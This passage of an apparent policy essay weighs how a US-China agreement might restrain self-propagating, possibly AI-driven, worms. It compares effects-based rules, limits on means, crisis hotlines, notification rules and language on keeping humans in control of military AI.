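Worms are hard to aim. In their survey of past outbreaks, Halstead and Righetti distinguish between harm that attackers intended, harm they foresaw, and harm they did not foresee, and they put NotPetya's damage to companies in Russia in the last group. Marcus Hutchins, who found WannaCry's kill switch, has suggested, based on flaws in its code, that it escaped before its makers were ready. A government could therefore sincerely intend to spare every hospital and still release a worm that reached hundreds of them.

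Strict liability would answer part of this objection, because the state would be responsible for everything its software disrupted, whatever its intentions. But the rule would still apply only after the damage. Conficker, a 2008 worm, infected about 10 million systems, but its makers never used the resulting network for a significant attack, apparently because they feared prosecution. Under a rule on effects, the owners of the infected machines would have had little basis for a complaint, even though the makers could have used the network at any time.

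Effects also need a definition. Halstead and Righetti judge that Stuxnet did relatively limited economic damage but may have had important geopolitical effects. Under a threshold set in dollars, it would count as minor. A worm that only copied documents might have no measurable effect.

Fei's proposal combines the two approaches by limiting a particular means against particular targets. The definition of a worm therefore matters in fewer cases, and the proposal may be easier to sign because it does not restrict military espionage. However, a government could aim a worm at a military network and disclaim responsibility when it reached a power company. Drafters could close this gap by applying the limit to the networks the worm reaches rather than the networks its operator targets.

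A treaty could also contain both rules separately. The effects rule would then be a backstop, as unauthorised access is in Californian law. A government that escaped the definition of self-propagation on a technicality would still be responsible for the effects on the hospital, and the exact wording of either rule would matter less.

### Confidence-building without a definition

Some specialists doubt that arms control is the right model for what Washington and Beijing are doing. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the dialogue and incident channel announced in September have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development in either country. Lonergan would rather judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help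 them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate.

A military hotline would not require governments to agree on a definition of self-propagation. Jiang proposes one on which a government could tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. ABC News reports that the United States and China also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, the American side had wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had floated the idea of asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

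These measures could start much sooner than a treaty and would help in an outbreak that neither government caused. But they depend on someone answering, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne cites, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls on the existing military line during the balloon incident of February 2023. Company reporting would also miss a worm that ran an open-weight model on a government's server.

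Notification and monitoring arrangements also need definitions, because officials have to know which events to report and agree on what to count. These definitions can be much rougher, though, since a false inclusion leads only to an unnecessary call. Wording that is too broad for a ban may therefore suit a notification rule. For instance, each government could agree to warn the other whenever software it had launched reached a second generation or turned up on a host outside its intended targets. A government would be very unlikely to disclose a quiet spying operation this way, but it might warn the other about an out-of-control worm that was heading for both countries' hospitals.

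### Comparison with the US-Chinese language on human control

After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Bessent said both sides had agreed that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work.

Bessent's sentence is much weaker than the decision definition when applied to a worm, because it covers only the launch of "major" operations. A worm can start on one unimportant machine and become major three days later without another launch.

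The Chinese government's account of the September summit, quoted by Lonergan, said more broadly that "AI must be kept under human control". "Kept" suggests control that lasts as long as the operation does. On that reading, a worm that its operators could neither direct nor stop would be a violation even if a general had ordered its release. A worm with a working off switch might be acceptable even if nobody had chosen its targets. The phrase would then address the risk of an unstoppable outbreak better than concerns about scale.

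The experts' proposals divide in a similar way. Sisson's proposal again concerns the launch. Jiang's red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems could cover a worm that a person released elsewhere and that then reached such a system by itself. For those systems, Jiang's proposal comes close to requiring a per-target decision.

Both governments have accepted human control more readily for nuclear weapons. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use them. That formula works tolerably well without a definition because using a nuclear weapon is a rare and unmistakable act, with one decision to control. A worm spreads through hundreds or thousands of small steps, and the formula does not specify which of them require human control.

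Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that American and Chinese experts in a dialogue that began in 2019 decided to write parallel glossaries so that each side could understand exactly what the other meant. In October 2025, Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* reported that the two sides had still not finished a mutually agreed glossary, and that "meaningful human control" was missing from the American terms. A rule on human control would therefore need as much drafting as a rule on self-propagation, and it would be harder to check because the operator holds the proof that a person was in control.
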